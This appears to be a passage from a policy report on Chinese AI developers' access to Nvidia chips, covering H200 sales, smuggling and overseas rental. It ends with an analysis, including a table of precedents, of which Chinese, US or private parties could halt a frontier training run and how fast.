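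The United States still permits the sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that he did not expect the policy to change, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Jensen Huang, who had campaigned for the sales, returned as chief executive three days later, but Nvidia did not announce that shipments would resume.

### Why companies still want Nvidia's chips

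Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training mainly because the software works better. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, full of bugs and poorly documented. Developers can train on Chinese chips when they have to, but at a higher cost.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that official encouragement cannot quickly solve this problem. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training while still trying to use Huawei's for inference. The account comes from anonymous sources, but it matches the official advice a year later to keep scarce H200s for training.

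Some Chinese developers may have trained models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest such training. The patterns alone can't show whether a developer used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad, which American rules generally allowed at the time.

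Prices on China's unofficial market also show how much demand is unmet. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) there, three times as much as a year earlier. Beijing's import limits are therefore holding back supply, but buyers are still not convinced that Chinese chips are good enough.

Renting data centres abroad lets Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips without importing them. Before the US rule of November 2026 on remote access, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that the big companies depend on this capacity and can't easily replace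 it at home.

Chinese policy may even encourage the practice, since a company that has to keep most of its H200s outside the mainland will presumably use them in a foreign data centre. China then avoids relying on American chips at home, but its companies rely on foreign hosts and on the US government, which can change the rules.

### Who could stop a training run

No Chinese or American authority is publicly known to have ordered a frontier developer to stop a training run. The closest precedents involve other kinds of computing or other parts of an AI company's business, so the speeds in the table are estimates.

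| Who could act | Procedure | Likely speed | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese regulators or a provincial government | A notice to the developer, or an order to the power company | Days | Sichuan's closure of bitcoin mines in 2021 |
| A Chinese state-owned host | An instruction from the officials above its managers | Hours or days | None public |
| A private host in either country | Suspension under its contract | Minutes to a day | Amazon's suspension of Parler |
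| The US government, against a lab at home | A court order, or a new use of national security powers | Days to months | The Pentagon's action against Anthropic |
| The US government, against a Chinese tenant abroad | Export rules that bind the host | Up to three months for existing sites | The November 2026 remote-access rule |

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. They let regulators suspend a service but exempt research that a company keeps to itself, so they are a poor legal basis for stopping a training run. To stop one, Chinese officials would more likely use their broader powers over security, energy or companies.

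Sichuan's crackdown on bitcoin mining is the best evidence of how fast Chinese authorities could act. On 18 June 2021 the province told power companies to find and shut down bitcoin mines within two days and named 26 suspected sites. The Cyberspace Administration acted almost as quickly against the ride-hailing company Didi that summer. It opened a security review two days after Didi's shares began trading in New York and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app two days later.

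A developer could challenge such an order in court, but under Chinese administrative law the order normally stays in force during the case. The developer also needs the same regulator's approval to offer its next model to the public, which it would have to consider before suing.

An order that works quickly may not have a lasting effect. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of bitcoin mining fell from 44 percent in May 2021 to zero in July, then returned to about 22 percent by September as miners resumed in secret. A frontier training run would be harder to hide, because it needs tens of thousands of linked chips and a large power supply in one place.

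In the United States, no federal law clearly lets an official stop a domestic training run because the model might be dangerous. The Pentagon formalized its action against Anthropic within days, but the action did not restrict the company's training and is still in court. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but the government needs legal grounds to request one.

An American cloud host can cut off a customer, as Amazon did with Parler, faster than the government could act. A training run on rented machines is therefore easier to stop than one at SpaceXAI or Google, which own theirs. If those companies refused to stop, officials would probably have to go to court. A private owner in China would have less protection, since officials could have the power company cut off its electricity instead.

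Several parties can intervene when a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia. Beijing can give orders to the company's managers in China, the data centre host can suspend its account, and Malaysia can cut the power. Washington can require the host to get a licence, but the grace period for existing sites is long enough to finish a 60-day training run that began in early December.
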